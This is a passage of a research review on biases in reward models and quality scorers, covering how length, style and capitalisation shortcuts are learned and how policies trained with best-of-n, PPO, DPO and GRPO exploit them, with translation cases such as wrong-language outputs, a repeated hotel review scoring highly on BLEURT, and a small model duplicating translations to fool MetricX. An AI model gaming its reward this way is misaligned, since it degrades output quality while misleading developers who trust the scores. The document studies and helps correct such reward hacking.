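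Verhoeven and colleagues found that the models improved most on training pairs where the user had strongly preferred one answer, which are presumably the easiest. The Bradley-Terry loss may encourage this, because it keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens. Widening the gap from 2 to 4 lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.02, even though the model already ranked the answers correctly.

The reward models used style as a shortcut, as well as length. PRISM contains answers from 21 chatbots, and the models learned to recognise the style of the popular chatbots. This made them less accurate on new pairs in which a popular chatbot had given the worse answer.

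The main experiments used a small language model with 1 billion parameters, but a reduced version with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions. The analysis groups length with other measures of complexity and finds associations rather than causes, so it doesn't show how much of the effect is due to word count alone.

### Where could a capitalisation bias come from?

Most of these studies did not measure the use of capital letters. Zhang and colleagues counted seven patterns, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features, and Fradkin and colleagues measured thirteen in Arena votes, but none of these was capitalisation. LMSYS and Zilinskas and colleagues also left it out of their style adjustments. Without a count of capitals in chosen and rejected answers, any explanation of where capitalisation bias comes from is conjecture.

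The explanations for length suggest some possible explanations for capitalisation. Annotators may dislike capitalised text because it reads as shouting. They may instead reject abusive or spam-like answers that happen to contain many capitals, which could explain why capitalising harmful words lowered a score so sharply in Pathmanathan and Huang's example. Or the reward model may have learned associations from its language model's training text, where "LOVE" probably appears in more enthusiastic passages than "love".

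Chance could also affect capitalisation bias more than length bias. Nearly every pair differs in length, but answers with whole words in capitals for emphasis are probably rare. Suppose only 20 pairs in a dataset have such capitals in just one answer, and people chose that answer in 13 of them. A model that relied on this cue alone would learn a bonus of ln(13/7), or 0.62, for capitals. Yet if people were indifferent to capitals, they would still choose the answer with capitals in 13 or more of the 20 pairs about 13% of the time. A model trained on another dataset could just as easily learn a penalty, which would fit the mixed results for capitals so far.

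## What does training against a biased reward model do?

A bias that changes few rankings among ordinary answers can still have a large effect once developers optimise against the reward model, because selection and training both favour answers whose scores the bias raises. Researchers have repeatedly seen answers grow much longer during training. It is harder to tell how much of this growth the reward model causes, since some common training formulas can lengthen answers by themselves.

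### The best of 16 answers

Take a language model whose answers vary independently in quality and length, and measure both in standard deviations from the average. Suppose the reward model's score is

score = quality + 0.5 × length

If quality and length follow bell curves, this score ranks the worse of two random answers higher about 15% of the time. Best-of-16 sampling with this score returns an answer that is, on average, 1.58 standard deviations better and 0.79 standard deviations longer than usual. With an unbiased score, the answer would be 1.77 standard deviations better on average and no longer than usual.

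The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The score's standard deviation is √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12, so the winner scores about 1.98 points above average. Quality accounts for 80% of the variance in the score (1 out of 1.25), so it contributes 80% of the winner's lead, or 1.58 points. The other 0.40 points come from length, which adds half a point per standard deviation.

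The bias reduces the gain in quality by only about a tenth, so a developer who checked only quality would see a success. Drawing more answers increases both the quality and the length of the selected answer. With 64 answers, it is 2.10 standard deviations better than average and 1.05 longer. However, an increase in length doesn't prove that the score is biased, because an unbiased score would also select longer answers if they tended to be better.

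### How PPO goes further

Best-of-n can only return an answer that the starting model wrote. PPO changes the policy, so each round of training starts from answers that the previous round lengthened. In the example, the best policy under the KL penalty has an average quality 1/β standard deviations above the starting model's and an average length 0.5/β standard deviations above it. With β at 0.5, those gains are 2 and 1 standard deviations. With β at 0.1, they are 10 and 5, and the starting model would write an answer 5 standard deviations longer than its average only about once in 3.5 million attempts.

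The two methods have very different KL divergences. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, cite a bound of log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n, which is 1.84 for 16 answers. The policy trained with β = 0.1 has a divergence of 62.5.

In this example, the KL penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction, so length grows half as much as quality whatever the value of β. As Eisenstein and colleagues note, the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors. In practice the ratio of length to quality probably gets worse as training continues, because a policy can still add words when it can't improve the answer. The reward model's training data also contains few comparisons between answers of such unusual length, so it has to extrapolate when scoring them.

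*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compared training against a frozen reward model with training against one that was updated during the run. The reward model was a network trained to tell expert answers from the policy's own. With the network frozen, the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. With continued retraining, answers grew only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the resulting policy won 84% of direct comparisons with the policy trained against the frozen network. The network learned from examples instead of preference pairs, but the result supports the idea that much of the growth in length comes from optimising against a fixed reward.

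### A reward for length alone

In the best-known PPO experiments on length, from 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained policies with 7 billion parameters against the three reward models whose correlations with length appear earlier. They then replaced each reward model with a formula that depended only on the number of tokens and gave the highest reward at a target length. They used language models to simulate people's choices between each trained policy's answers and the starting model's.

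| Dataset | Length before training (tokens) | Length after, learned reward | Length after, length-only reward | Wins, learned reward | Wins, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 118 | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 252 | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 98 | 63% | 64% |

Training with a reward based only on length worked about as well as training with the learned reward on all three datasets. Even if the judges preferred long answers, that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48%, even though those answers were longer, averaging 141 tokens.

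The KL penalty may explain the difference. Without it, the length-only policy wrote longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD but won only 53% and 51% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive text, which the starting model would rarely write, so the policy has to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. If so, rewarding length alone improved the content indirectly.

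They also compared the scores of outputs of similar length, in bands of 20 tokens. In this comparison, 2% of the gain in score from PPO remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure rests on little evidence, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, where the lengths overlapped more, 15% of the gain remained. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so there was less room to raise scores by writing more.

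No countermeasure worked on every dataset. Tripling the KL penalty cut the WebGPT answers to 120 tokens, but they won only 45% of comparisons with the standard PPO policy's answers, hardly better than the starting model's 42%. Rescaling the scores gave similarly short answers and a win rate of 49%. Subtracting a length penalty stopped the score from rising on two of the three datasets.

The best result came from changing the preference data. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from the Stack dataset until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO. But the same balancing gave a win rate of only 44% on RLCD, and on WebGPT the reward model was barely better than chance.

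### Why averaging reward models doesn't cure it

If each reward model makes different mistakes, averaging their scores should help. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five versions of the language model T5, each with a different random seed, and building a reward model on each. They then trained policies with PPO against the combined score.

In a dataset of Reddit post summaries, the summaries people chose were slightly longer than those they rejected. Training doubled the length of the policy's summaries, making them far longer than either group, and also doubled the amount of text copied from the post. In a chatbot dataset, people showed no overall preference for lists, which made up about 8% of both chosen and rejected answers. After training, about half of the policy's answers were lists.

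Training can also shorten answers when brevity makes it easier to score well. With a reward for factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a brief, vague summary has fewer chances to contradict its source.

To see why averaging fails, suppose each of the five reward models gives a score of

quality + 0.5 × length + its own random error

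Averaging the reward models cuts the variance of their random error to a fifth but leaves the length bonus at 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of reward models grows, the policy approaches the one that is best under their shared, biased average.

Eisenstein and colleagues also tried a more cautious rule that lowers the score when the reward models disagree, but it can't detect a mistake that all the models make. They suggest that reward models disagree usefully when answers are close in quality, but extrapolate in the same way to answers far from their training data.

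Averaging still improved the results. With the largest reward models in the ensemble and best-of-64 sampling, the chosen summaries beat those from the starting model 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a typical single reward model. The judge was a bigger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's biases.

### How DPO lengthens answers

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but models trained with it can still produce longer answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on two public datasets. In Anthropic's HH data, the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The trained policies' answers were about twice as long on average.

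The DPO loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that this encourages verbosity if the chosen answers are systematically longer. One easy way for the policy to fit such pairs is to become less likely to stop early. This explains why answers get longer, but not why they double in length when the chosen ones are only 5% to 8% longer.

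Park and colleagues measured how the scores from a DPO policy's implicit reward model varied with answer length. The scores had little or no correlation with length on answers from the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of their variance on the policy's own answers. A test on the preference data alone would therefore have missed the correlation. DPO trains only on the fixed preference pairs, so nothing in the loss corrects the policy when it starts writing answers longer than any it has trained on.

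Within the first tenth of the first pass through the HH data, the model's answers grew to almost twice the length of the starting model's. Their win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was highest at that point, and further training made the answers longer without raising it. GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher, so the early peak may partly reflect that bias.

Park and colleagues also found that answer length is only weakly related to KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. When they added a length term to the loss, some policies diverged much more than tightly constrained ones but wrote answers of the same average length. Limiting the divergence is therefore a crude way to control length, because it also restricts useful changes.

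### Can the training formula lengthen answers by itself?

The reward may not be to blame for all of this growth. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, studied GRPO, a variant of PPO that developers often use to train reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and calculates an advantage for each one:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

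Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with positive advantages and lowers it for tokens in answers with negative advantages. The standard formula also divides each answer's contribution by its length. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other 400. Each token in the short answer contributes −0.01, and each token in the long one only −0.0025. The policy therefore learns to avoid long wrong answers less strongly than short ones. Among correct answers, the same division favours shorter ones.

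To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition maths problems. A program gave a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, so the reward could not favour length itself. With standard GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Removing the divisions by length and by standard deviation largely prevented this and made wrong answers substantially shorter on the test problems.

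The experiment removed both divisions at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Answers also got longer as the reward rose in the corrected version, and some of the added length may have been useful reasoning. But the comparison shows that answers can become needlessly long even when the reward is an exact check of correctness.

Later papers disagree about the size of the effect. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone, as the formula predicts. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is usually small in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance, and larger in the related method GSPO. By this reasoning, answers should get longer over time if the policy is usually wrong and shorter if it is usually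 right.

The way the loss is averaged also affects answer length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that averaging the loss over tokens favours verbose correct answers, whereas Liu and colleagues find that dividing by each answer's length favours short correct ones. Explaining a rise in length therefore requires knowing exactly how the software calculates the loss.

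Part of the growth on WebGPT in the older PPO results could also have come from the code. Singhal and colleagues used TRL, an open-source training library, and Liu and colleagues list TRL's PPO code among five implementations that divide by answer length. Liu and colleagues examined the code in 2025, so the version used in 2023 may have differed, but they report that the problem predates GRPO.

The training formula is unlikely to explain all of the increase in length. Singhal and colleagues changed only the data used to train the reward model, and on Stack the resulting answers were shorter than the starting model's. Best-of-n sampling has no training formula, and the DPO loss doesn't divide by length, yet both can produce longer answers. The reward and the formula can each lengthen answers, and the PPO runs don't show how much each contributed.

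### Training runs from 2025 and 2026

Answers still get longer when developers train against newer reward models. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train two Qwen3 models against the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 reward model based on Llama. It also tested multiplying each reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer. The table shows the results on two sets of chat prompts, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

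| Policy | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard length (tokens) | AlpacaEval score | AlpacaEval length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO with rescaled reward | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
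| Qwen3-8B, GRPO with rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Standard GRPO at least doubled the length of answers in all four comparisons. The extra text seems to have added little, since the policies trained with the rescaled reward scored at least as well with much shorter answers. On AlpacaEval, the smaller policy's score fell during standard training while its answers became 2.7 times as long.

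Fein and colleagues found that this reward model penalised padded maths answers, but it may still favour length in chat, where a longer answer can cover more of what the user might want. The GRPO formula in Li and colleagues' paper doesn't divide by answer length, which makes the reward model a more likely cause of the growth in length. But training code can differ from the published formula, as Liu and colleagues found for PPO. The rescaled reward's success doesn't show that the reward model caused the growth, because a length penalty can offset growth from any source.

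Longer answers need not be less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against the same reward model, also using GRPO. Without a length penalty, the Llama model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, stayed at its starting level over four runs.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on an open reasoning model, also describes reward models that favoured longer answers. Tests and corrections before training often failed to stop the policy from exploiting this bias, so the developers monitored length during training and recalibrated the reward model whenever answers got longer without getting better. The failure of the earlier tests fits Park and colleagues' finding that a bias can be nearly invisible until the policy starts producing unusual answers.

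*CoRe* (2026) reports a case from a large video search service, where a language model rewrites users' queries. During a pilot, the policy learned to add clauses covering several things the user might have meant. The relevance model gave slightly higher scores for overlapping words, so these broader queries earned more reward. The system also cut off long queries before scoring them, so text beyond the limit was not penalised. The developers could not tell from the reward alone that queries were exceeding the limit.

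### Could training produce capitals?

None of these studies reports a policy that learned to write in capitals. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked lists, copying, numbers and length, and most of the others tracked only length, so a modest rise in capitals could have gone unnoticed.

A preference for capitals might also be harder for a policy to discover. In the single-word test described earlier, one reward model scored "LOVE" 0.97 points above "love". With β at 0.1, the best possible policy would multiply the odds of "LOVE" by about 16,000. If the starting model wrote "LOVE" once for every 10,000 times it wrote "love", that policy would write "LOVE" more often than "love".

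But a policy has to write "LOVE" before training can reinforce it. At that starting rate, only about one in 600 groups of 16 answers would contain the capitalised form, so a short training run might hardly ever reward it. Length varies in almost every group, so a preference for longer answers can affect the policy from the first update. A policy that already used capitals for emphasis would have more chances to learn from a bonus for them, much as a chatbot that already writes lists can learn to write more of them.

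## What goes wrong when the reward scores translations?

A translation should carry over everything in the source text and add nothing, which makes translation a good test of reward models. Adding a sentence that has no counterpart in the source is an error, and so is leaving one out, whereas people may disagree about whether an extra sentence in a chatbot's answer is padding or useful detail. Software can also catch the crudest translation mistakes, such as writing in the wrong language.

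Models trained to maximise translation scores have produced overlong translations, text in the wrong language and, in one experiment, the same hotel review for hundreds of different sentences. However, several translation scorers give longer translations lower scores.

### Three ways to score a translation

Ordinary reward models learn from comparisons, whereas quality estimation models learn from people's ratings of individual translations. Some raters give each translation one overall mark. Others follow a scheme called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which they mark every error and add up the penalties, typically 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Reference-based metrics, the third type, compare the translation with one that a person wrote. Quality estimation needs only the source text and the translation, so developers can use it to train a translation model on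 any text in the source language.

*M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, tested both ordinary reward models and prompted language models on translation. It used a dataset in which human translators had rated five translations of each source text from 1 to 6. The easy set pairs the best translation with the worst. The hard set pairs two of the other three, with ratings close together. From German to English, GPT-4o picked the better translation in 87% of easy pairs and 71% of hard ones. URM, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, did so in 89% and 67%.

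The hard pairs are closer in quality, so the drop doesn't show that surface features misled the models. But a translation model in training mostly produces candidates this close in quality, so a small bias could change which one scores highest.

### Rising rewards, worse translations

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used quality estimation models as rewards. The translation model generated eight candidate translations for each source sentence, and the researchers trained it on the candidate that the quality estimation model picked as best. They repeated this for 10 or 20 rounds and tracked quality with BLEURT, a reference-based metric.

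When one quality estimation model, COMET-QE-DA, supplied the reward, the reward rose while BLEURT fell in three of four set-ups. In the worst set-up, a 1.3-billion-parameter model translated between English and Ukrainian and between Ukrainian and Czech. Its average BLEURT score on the test set dropped from 59.4 to 41.4. Another reference-based metric, COMET, rose from 71.2 to 73.6, although many outputs were in the wrong language. He et al. suggest that COMET and COMET-QE are similar enough to miss the same errors.

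One published example compares the reward scores of three outputs for the same Chinese sentence. The correct translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", scored 2.84. A version that added five tips, such as never drinking alone, scored 5.60, and a German translation scored 4.58.

The German output is about as long as the English one, so length can't explain its higher score. The overlong output looks like a case of length bias, but the quality estimation model may instead have rewarded completeness. The correct translation ends in a colon and reads like a fragment, while the longer one reads like a finished text. A version padded with meaningless words might have scored much lower.

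An earlier test supports this distinction between fluent additions and crude ones. Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *DEMETR*, made about 31,000 English translations with one deliberate error each and measured how far each error lowered the scores from various metrics. They expressed the drop as a share of the drop caused by an empty translation:

sensitivity = (score of the original − score with the error) / (score of the original − score of an empty translation)

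The learned metrics had sensitivities of only 0.03 to 0.12 to a plausible added word that changed the meaning, such as turning "plants" into "power plants". Their sensitivities to repeating the last word four times, which readers would easily spot, were 0.09 to 0.72. Using such a metric as the reward would discourage a translation model from repeating itself but do little to stop it from inventing details.

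To prevent this, He et al. gave a candidate translation a score of minus infinity, so that it could not be selected, if the ratio of its length to the source's fell outside a set range or if software detected that it was in the wrong language. In the worst set-up, training raised BLEURT from 59.4 to 65.9 with this rule, but lowered it to 41.4 without it. In a set-up with Llama 2 where ordinary training had already worked well, the rule made almost no difference (69.5 against 69.6).

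Professional translators also compared Llama 2's translations before and after training with the rule. They judged the trained model's translation to be at least as good in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. This confirms that the rewards can improve translation, but it doesn't test the rule, since the translators didn't see outputs from training without it. They also didn't check the Ukrainian and Czech translations, where the worst failures occurred.

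The rule also misses invented details that leave the length ratio within the normal range, and language identification is unreliable for languages with very little written text.

### Repairing the reward one fault at a time

The same faults appeared with a newer quality estimation model. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter model that translates between about 100 languages. The reward came from Google's MetricX-24, which scores translations from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. To fix the faults, they then added a language check, which gave any output in the wrong language the minimum score of −25, and a word alignment score, which measured how well the words of the source and the translation matched.

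Both columns of the table show results for translation out of a set of major languages. BLEU, here in a multilingual version, measures how much wording a translation shares with a human reference. xCOMET is a learned metric, and the researchers assigned its lowest score to outputs in the wrong language.

| Reward | Wrong language | Mean length (tokens) | BLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
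| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62.0 | – | – |

When MetricX was the only reward, more than nine in ten outputs were in the wrong language, because MetricX can't identify which language the user asked for. Those outputs were also shorter, but this may be unrelated to missing content, because token counts vary so much between languages.

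Once the language check was in place, translations averaged 79 tokens, against 62 for the human references. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in BLEU to over-translation, meaning added content. But LLaMAX's translations already averaged 83 tokens before training, so the reward failed to correct the excess length rather than causing it. In the paper's example, the translation of a sentence about the safety of gymnastics adds a clause saying athletes can train without worrying, and MetricX still gives it −2.05, which is close to perfect.

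The word alignment score addresses this by penalising words without a counterpart. If a source has m words, the translation has n, and the software finds k matching pairs, then

precision = k / n, recall = k / m

alignment = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a ten-word source has a ten-word translation and every word matches, the alignment score is 1. Adding five words that match nothing lowers precision to 0.67 and the alignment score to 0.8. Liu and colleagues multiplied this score by 20 before adding it to the reward, so the five extra words lower the reward by 4 points, nearly as much as a major error does. Leaving words out also lowers the alignment score, by reducing recall.

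This brought the average length down to 65 tokens and raised BLEU above its starting value. It also created a new way to raise the score without translating better, because copying words from the source produces excellent matches. The researchers therefore added software that detects and removes passages in a second language before scoring.

In a separate test of different weights for the alignment score, raising the weight from 0 to 20 improved BLEU from 12.88 to 19.71 but worsened the average MetricX score from −4.38 to −5.27, so a developer who used only MetricX would have rejected the repair. However, BLEU can penalise a good translation that uses different words from the reference. Human annotators preferred the fully repaired model to the original LLaMAX by 42% to 24% from Azerbaijani to Portuguese and by 51% to 10% from English to Kannada; the rest were ties. They did not compare it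 with the model trained without word alignment.

In one of the paper's failures, a translation model with 0.5 billion parameters learned during early runs to write each translation twice. MetricX can work with or without a human reference, which it receives as extra text after the translation, and it apparently treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. The small model did this in every case, while the larger models never did. Someone who saw only the lengths and scores could easily have mistaken this for length bias.

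*MO-GRPO* (2025) also found the wrong-language fault when Llama was trained to translate into Chinese with two rewards at once. Standard GRPO raised the share of outputs that weren't in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%. A large penalty for such outputs cut it to 1.2%. Rebalancing the two rewards, the paper's main proposal, cut it to 5.6% without the penalty. Standard GRPO caused no such collapse in another language model, Qwen, so whether a faulty reward does damage depends partly on the model being trained.

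### One hotel review for every sentence

Translation models can learn to exploit some reference-based metrics too, even though these metrics compare each output with a correct translation. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* by training small translation models to maximise one metric at a time while monitoring their scores on the others.

Training an English-to-German translation model to maximise BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15%, while its BLEU score fell to zero. The model had learned to produce a clumsy German hotel review that praises the location and the helpful staff. The two most common versions of the review made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test outputs. On BLEURT's scale, which runs roughly from 0 to 1, the review scored 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was the letter "a", and 0.83 when it was an English sentence about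 sunshine. BLEURT doesn't receive the source text, so it can't detect that the review is unrelated to the source, but it should have given the review low scores for not matching the references.

Yan and colleagues trace the review to the training data. The parallel texts used to train the translation models contained many hotel reviews, which made such sentences easy to produce. BLEURT's training data came partly from similar texts, which may be why it scored these sentences highly. Another metric, BARTScore, gave high scores to "Mallorca!" repeated many times. It uses a language model's estimate of how probable a text is, and repetition is easy to predict.

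The review is much longer than "123" or "a", but the experiment doesn't isolate length, and a different text of the same length might score badly. The result makes BLEURT less trustworthy as a measure in other work, including He and colleagues' experiments. Their main finding still holds, because BLEURT fell in their runs, and a flaw that inflates BLEURT can't easily explain a fall. Yan and colleagues made the metrics more robust by combining them with other metrics, or by adding the standard training loss, which rewards the translation model for predicting the reference translation word by word.

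### Scorers that mark down length

In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured length bias in quality estimation with two experiments. In the first, they took professional translations they considered error-free and joined consecutive segments of one or two sentences into longer passages. A five-segment passage should score as high as a one-segment passage, but all six scorers they tested gave it a lower score in every language pair.

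In the second, a language model rephrased translations to produce a shorter and a longer version of the same text. The researchers kept 1,759 pairs in which two professional translators both judged the versions equal in quality. An unbiased scorer should prefer the shorter version about half the time.

| Scorer | Fall from one to five segments (100-point scale) | Prefers shorter, from English | Prefers shorter, into English |
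|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 4.0–8.0 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 1.5–5.6 | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | not tested | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 2.5–9.3 | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 5.4–13.5 | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 1.8–8.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | not tested | 40.6% | 42.2% |

A minor error lowers the score by 4 points on this scale, so most scorers rated the flawless long passages as if they contained one or two minor errors. The second experiment is more relevant to training, where all the candidates translate the same source. Its effects are smaller, and some favour shorter text while others favour longer text. With 844 pairs from English and 915 into English, chance would move a result by about 1.7 points either way. The bias towards shorter text is therefore clear for MetricX on translations from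 English and for CometKiwi on translations into English, but weak or absent in the other results from learned scorers. Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favoured the longer version in both directions.

The first effect probably comes from the training data. In the human ratings used to train MetricX, few long texts were free of errors, because a long text has more places to go wrong. Suppose annotators take off an average of 2 points per segment. A model that couldn't detect errors would do best by predicting a loss of 2 points for one segment and 10 points for five. Its predictions would be right on average, but it would mark down every long passage that had no errors.

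To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues retrained MetricX to predict errors per unit of length instead of total errors, then multiplied by the length to recover a normal score. This reduced the penalty on passages of more than three segments. Larger versions of MetricX were no less biased towards shorter paraphrases than smaller ones, so the bias doesn't seem to come from a lack of capacity. But the retraining test covers only the growing passages, so it doesn't explain why some scorers prefer the shorter of two equal paraphrases.

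The retraining result is good evidence that the direction of a length bias can depend on the data. Chat preferences usually favour longer answers, whereas error counts give longer texts lower marks, and MetricX learned to penalise length. The chat and translation results come from different models and tasks, but MetricX's bias changed when the same type of model was trained to predict something different from each rating. Nobody has run a comparable test on the newer reward models that penalised padded maths answers.

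A scorer that favours short translations on average can still reward an overlong one. MetricX gave a high score to the gymnastics sentence with its invented clause. Training LLaMAX against MetricX with only a language check shortened its translations by just 4 tokens, leaving them far longer than the references. A weak average penalty for length has little effect when the scorer barely penalises false additions.

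### When a language model is the judge

Some developers ask a large language model to score each translation instead of using a quality estimation model. *Deep Reasoning Translation via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and Zhou, 2025) applies this approach to English literature translated into Chinese. The paper's system, DeepTrans, writes out its reasoning before it translates, and DeepSeek-V3 scores the translation from 0 to 100.

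In pilot runs, the translations sometimes contained explanations. The researchers therefore added a second prompt for DeepSeek-V3 to classify each output as only a translation, a translation with an explanation, or only an explanation. If the output contained any explanation, the whole reward became zero. The paper doesn't report how the judge scored translations with explanations before this change, so the explanations may have come from the original language model rather than from the reward.

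Halfway through training, DeepTrans began to write in the style of classical Chinese literature. CometKiwi's scores fell sharply, but GPT-4o, a separate judge, still rated the translations above those from the start of training. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a bias in GPT-4o towards an ornate style that many modern readers would find unsuitable.

Their examples show that the style also added content that was not in the source. At this stage, DeepTrans translated "The note was rather short" as a line that means roughly "Though brief, the note expressed a thousand feelings". By three quarters of the way through training, DeepTrans had dropped the addition and largely returned to a plain style.

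In another run, the judge marked translations on a 3-point scale, and the classical style kept getting stronger until the end of training. The translation of "One evening she came home elated" added light footsteps and a smile like a flower in the sunset. Wang and colleagues suggest that a coarse scale doesn't register small improvements, so the translation model isn't rewarded for moving away from a style that already scores well. This is plausible, but the plain style did return with a 5-point scale, and with so few runs, chance could have played a part.

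*GRRM* (2026) also argues that judges that mark one translation at a time miss small differences in quality. It trains a judge that ranks a group of candidates together, and reports less reward hacking as a result. A drawback of ranking is that one candidate still comes first even when all of them are poor.

### Capital letters

Some of the few controlled tests of letter case come from research on translation metrics, although they cover only lower case. In DEMETR, Karpinska and colleagues put whole sentences, or just the first word, into lower case. The first change should lower the score only a little, since an English sentence without capitals contains a minor error. BERTScore, which compares the words of a translation with those of a human reference, had a sensitivity of 0.33 to this change, compared with 0.044 to a wrong number. Other metrics showed the same pattern less strongly.

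Removing the capitals therefore lowered the score about seven times as much as getting a number wrong. One sentence in the dataset is about a consulate that opened in 1979. Judging by these averages, BERTScore would probably score a properly capitalised translation with the date 1997 above a lower-case translation with the right date. Karpinska and colleagues did not test this directly, because they compared each faulty version only with the original. Still, this is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that letter case can make a wrong statement score higher than a right one.

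COMET-QE, the quality estimation model in the study, gave higher scores to translations without their final full stop 88% of the time. It also did no better than chance at distinguishing a real translation from an unrelated sentence.

A metric's sensitivity to case doesn't necessarily cause trouble in training. When Yan and colleagues trained translation models to maximise BERTScore, training settled within a few steps and the other metrics stayed fairly stable. The models had learned from ordinary text and presumably used capitals correctly from the start, so they had little to gain from changing their capitalisation. DEMETR has no translations written entirely in capitals, and none of the training studies reports counting capitals. The studies that translate into Chinese could not have found an effect in the translations themselves, because Chinese script has no upper case.

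## Can the biases be removed, and at what cost?

Developers can make a reward model less sensitive to length or layout, and most published methods succeed by the measure their inventors chose. The drawbacks tend to fall outside that measure. A corrected model may give lower scores to long answers that people wanted, and a policy trained against it may learn another way to raise its score.

### A separate score for length

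One method gives length its own score and then discards it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, built a reward model with two outputs, a quality score Q and a length score L. During training, the Bradley-Terry rule compares the sums Q + L, so the two outputs together have to explain people's choices. An extra term in the loss pushes them apart:

length term = |correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length

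This term reaches its minimum of −1 when Q is uncorrelated with length and L is perfectly correlated with it. Another term discourages the two outputs from using the same internal features. After training, developers drop L and use only Q to train the policy.

The researchers trained the model on about 22,000 pairs from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations ranked by volunteers. On test answers, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, so by this measure the length bias almost vanished. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

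The results look less impressive when the test pairs are split by which answer people chose. Where people chose the longer answer, accuracy fell from 86.8% with an ordinary reward model to 82.4% with Q. Where they chose the shorter one, it rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, so Q still ranked more than half of those pairs wrongly. Since people chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, these figures imply that Q favours the longer answer about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary model.

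Some of that preference may be justified, if the longer answers were better. But the length term can also miss length bias, because it uses correlations across a batch of answers to many different prompts, while each choice is between two answers to the same prompt. Q can be uncorrelated with length across the batch and still favour the longer answer to most prompts.

Policies trained with Q did improve. GPT-4 compared their answers with the starting model's, and Chen and colleagues plotted the results against average length, so that a policy couldn't win just by writing more. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, policies trained with Q did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model, for both PPO and a simpler training method. Eight students also preferred the Q-trained policies' answers to those of policies that wrote at similar length but had been trained with an ordinary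 reward model and a length penalty.

### Subtracting the usual score for each length

A developer can also correct the scores of a finished reward model without retraining it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as the sum of a true score and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus from the average score of answers of similar length, then subtract it:

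corrected score = score − average score at that length

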